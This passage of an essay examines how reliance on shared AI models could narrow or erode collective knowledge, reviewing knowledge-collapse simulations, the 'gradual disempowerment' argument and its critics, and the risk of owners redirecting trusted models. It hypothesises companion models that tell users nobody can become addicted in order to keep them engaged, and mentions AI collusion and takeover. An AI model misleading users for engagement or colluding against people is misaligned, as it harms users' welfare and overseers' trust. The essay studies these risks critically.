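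Science also relies on people who disagree with the majority. For much of the twentieth century, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes most of them. If each of 1,000 doctors independently had a 0.3% chance of testing such an unpopular idea, the chance that at least one would test it would be 95%. If a shared assistant talked most of them out of it, and the individual chance fell to 0.03%, the chance that anyone would test it would drop to 26%. A survey of doctors' opinions would barely show the difference. Ted Underwood similarly argues that human disagreement is "a load-bearing part of the system" on panels that award research grants, and that an automated replacement would develop blind spots.

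Models could also help more people notice an error. An assistant trained on the whole medical literature might show a doctor a forgotten case report that contradicts the textbook. This benefit depends on whether models tend to bring up such evidence unprompted, which a test of average accuracy doesn't measure.

### What a society knows

Even if the consensus is right, people could lose knowledge that lies far from it. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates this with a bell-shaped distribution that represents the truth, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. People can pay full price for a sample from the whole distribution, or less for an AI-assisted sample from nearer the middle. Public knowledge is estimated from the 100 most recent samples, and its distance from the truth ranges from 0 (the two distributions are identical) to 1 (they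 don't overlap). After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 if AI-assisted samples are full price, 0.22 if they are 20% cheaper and 0.40 if they are 50% cheaper.

People in the model can still seek out rare knowledge if they know it is valuable. They may not know this, because each generation learns what is worth looking for from what the last one preserved. For example, if hardly anyone writes that loneliness can lead to addiction, few researchers will think of studying the link.

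The result depends on the assumption that AI answers stay near the middle. A model that made obscure papers easier to find would broaden public knowledge instead. Peterson also notes that the Chinese scholar Yeh Meng-te complained in the twelfth century that the spread of books was harming scholarship and causing readers to repeat errors, though few people today would want to give up books.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reach a similar conclusion even for very accurate AI. In their model, good decisions require both general knowledge, such as how addiction treatments work, and knowledge of one's own situation. People acquire both when they work a problem out for themselves, and some of the general knowledge reaches others, as when someone who has stopped drinking tells a forum what helped. An AI that gives precise personal advice makes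 much of this effort unnecessary. Each user makes a better decision today, but people share less general knowledge, and with less to build on, further effort becomes less worthwhile. If people cut back their effort readily enough and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. The paper cites reduced activity on the programming site Stack Overflow, and on Wikipedia articles for which ChatGPT is a good substitute, as early signs of a decline.

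*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that this result depends on how strongly people reduce their effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure. It also finds their assumption that AI can't create general knowledge increasingly hard to defend. In an extension of their model, AI can produce some new knowledge, and the collapse then leaves some general knowledge in place. Acemoglu and colleagues show that regulators could prevent the collapse by deliberately making AI advice less precise, but *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* considers this politically unrealistic. A less controversial conclusion is that societies should support the institutions that collect and check what people learn.

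### A culture that no longer needs people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a much worse outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment*. People influence society by voting and by choosing what to buy, but also because the economy, the state and culture can't function without them. A movement whose ideas left its members unable to work or bring up children would lose ground to other movements. If AI does most of the work, this constraint disappears, and ideas that are bad for people can spread as long as they benefit whatever is spreading them. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power.

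Suppose companies compete to sell AI companions, and the models whose users stay longest tend to say that nobody can become addicted to a companion. Users who believe this spend more, and some repeat it online, where the next models learn it. Employers today would have a strong reason to object if their staff stayed up all night talking to chatbots, but they would lose that reason if the economy ran without human workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such changes in culture, the economy and politics would reinforce one another until people had permanently lost control over their future.

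The economist Tyler Cowen replied in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) that humans never controlled cultural evolution. He also sees no reason why AI systems in China and America would collude against people, and expects cheap models and widespread ownership to keep power divided. But the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't require collusion. Rival models already share many leanings without anyone coordinating them, and competing companies can all respond to the same incentive, as in the example of the companions. Divided ownership therefore protects less against behaviour that profits every owner than against collusion.

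*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a more detailed reply, arguing that even if AI produces most culture, people will still own most of the wealth, so their tastes will determine which culture sells. People who fall for harmful ideas will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who flourish. The process would also be slow enough for societies to notice and respond. The post therefore concludes that all humans losing power is much less likely than misaligned AI taking over or a small elite gaining concentrated power.

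This reply works best for harms that other people can see. People might well avoid an AI companion after watching it ruin a friend's marriage. But a false belief about history or the distant future can spread widely without making any individual believer worse off. The post also describes a way its defence might fail, in which people who profit from using flawed AI could come to prefer ideologies that excuse it, and then buy assistants that play down the risks.

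*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises such scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so they are unlikely to lose power steadily without opposition. A small example comes from the eight-week chatbot trial by Velez and colleagues, in which participants who felt that the app was pushing a view became less willing to use it. But people can resist only if they recognise that something is wrong, and they may notice the loss of their jobs long before they notice a change in what they take for granted.

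### Who could redirect a trusted model, and who would notice

The benefits of convergence last only while the shared source stays accurate. If many people trust a few models, whoever controls those models can reach all of those people, and *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that authority over what people know then becomes concentrated in a few institutions, many of them private. Users may trust a model more about things they can't check if it has often been right about things they could. A record of accuracy therefore makes the model more useful to its users, but also to an owner or government that wants to mislead them.

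The partisan reactions to Grok offer some protection, because an owner can't easily mislead people who already distrust the model. But that distrust also keeps them from accepting its correct answers. If each party trusts a different chatbot, society is harder to mislead all at once, but it loses much of the shared reality that Matthews hopes for.

Comparing models can reveal an error if their mistakes are independent. Suppose two models each judge 80% of posts correctly as true or false. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of posts, and 94% of their shared verdicts are correct. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every post and are still right only 80% of the time. Among the posts Perplexity could resolve in a check by Wack and Warren, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of Grok's "false" ones. We can't tell from this agreement alone how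 often both were wrong.

Human fact-checking is more independent, but chatbots may be displacing it. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports that after Grok's launch on X, requests for volunteer fact-checks fell below their previous trend, as did the numbers of contributors, notes and ratings. The trend alone can't prove that Grok was the cause. If it was, X lost some of the people who could have found mistakes in Grok's quick answers. Human fact-checkers also help models directly. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that 15 models given more than 6,000 political claims struggled to match professional fact-checkers' ratings, but did better when supplied with selected evidence.

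A simulation by Collins and co-authors, described in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), suggests that people would catch an error themselves if they could tell that a copied answer had failed. It builds on Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of cultural evolution. Copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, but as more people copy, fewer find out when the world has changed, and the population ends up no better off than if everyone had learned independently. Adding an AI that learns from the population's average left the paradox in place, but letting people who had copied a wrong answer notice the failure and learn for themselves removed it.

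Once a developer knows about an error in a central system, one update can correct the answer for every user, which isn't possible on social media. The update does nothing for people who learned the old answer and never ask again, and they may not respond to new evidence either if the population has passed the lock-in threshold. But the developer has to discover the error first. A wrong drug dose will eventually show up in patients' results, but to find out whether calling addiction a "disease" is harmful, someone would have to suspect it and then run a trial in which some patients were taught that addiction is a disease and others that it is a habit.
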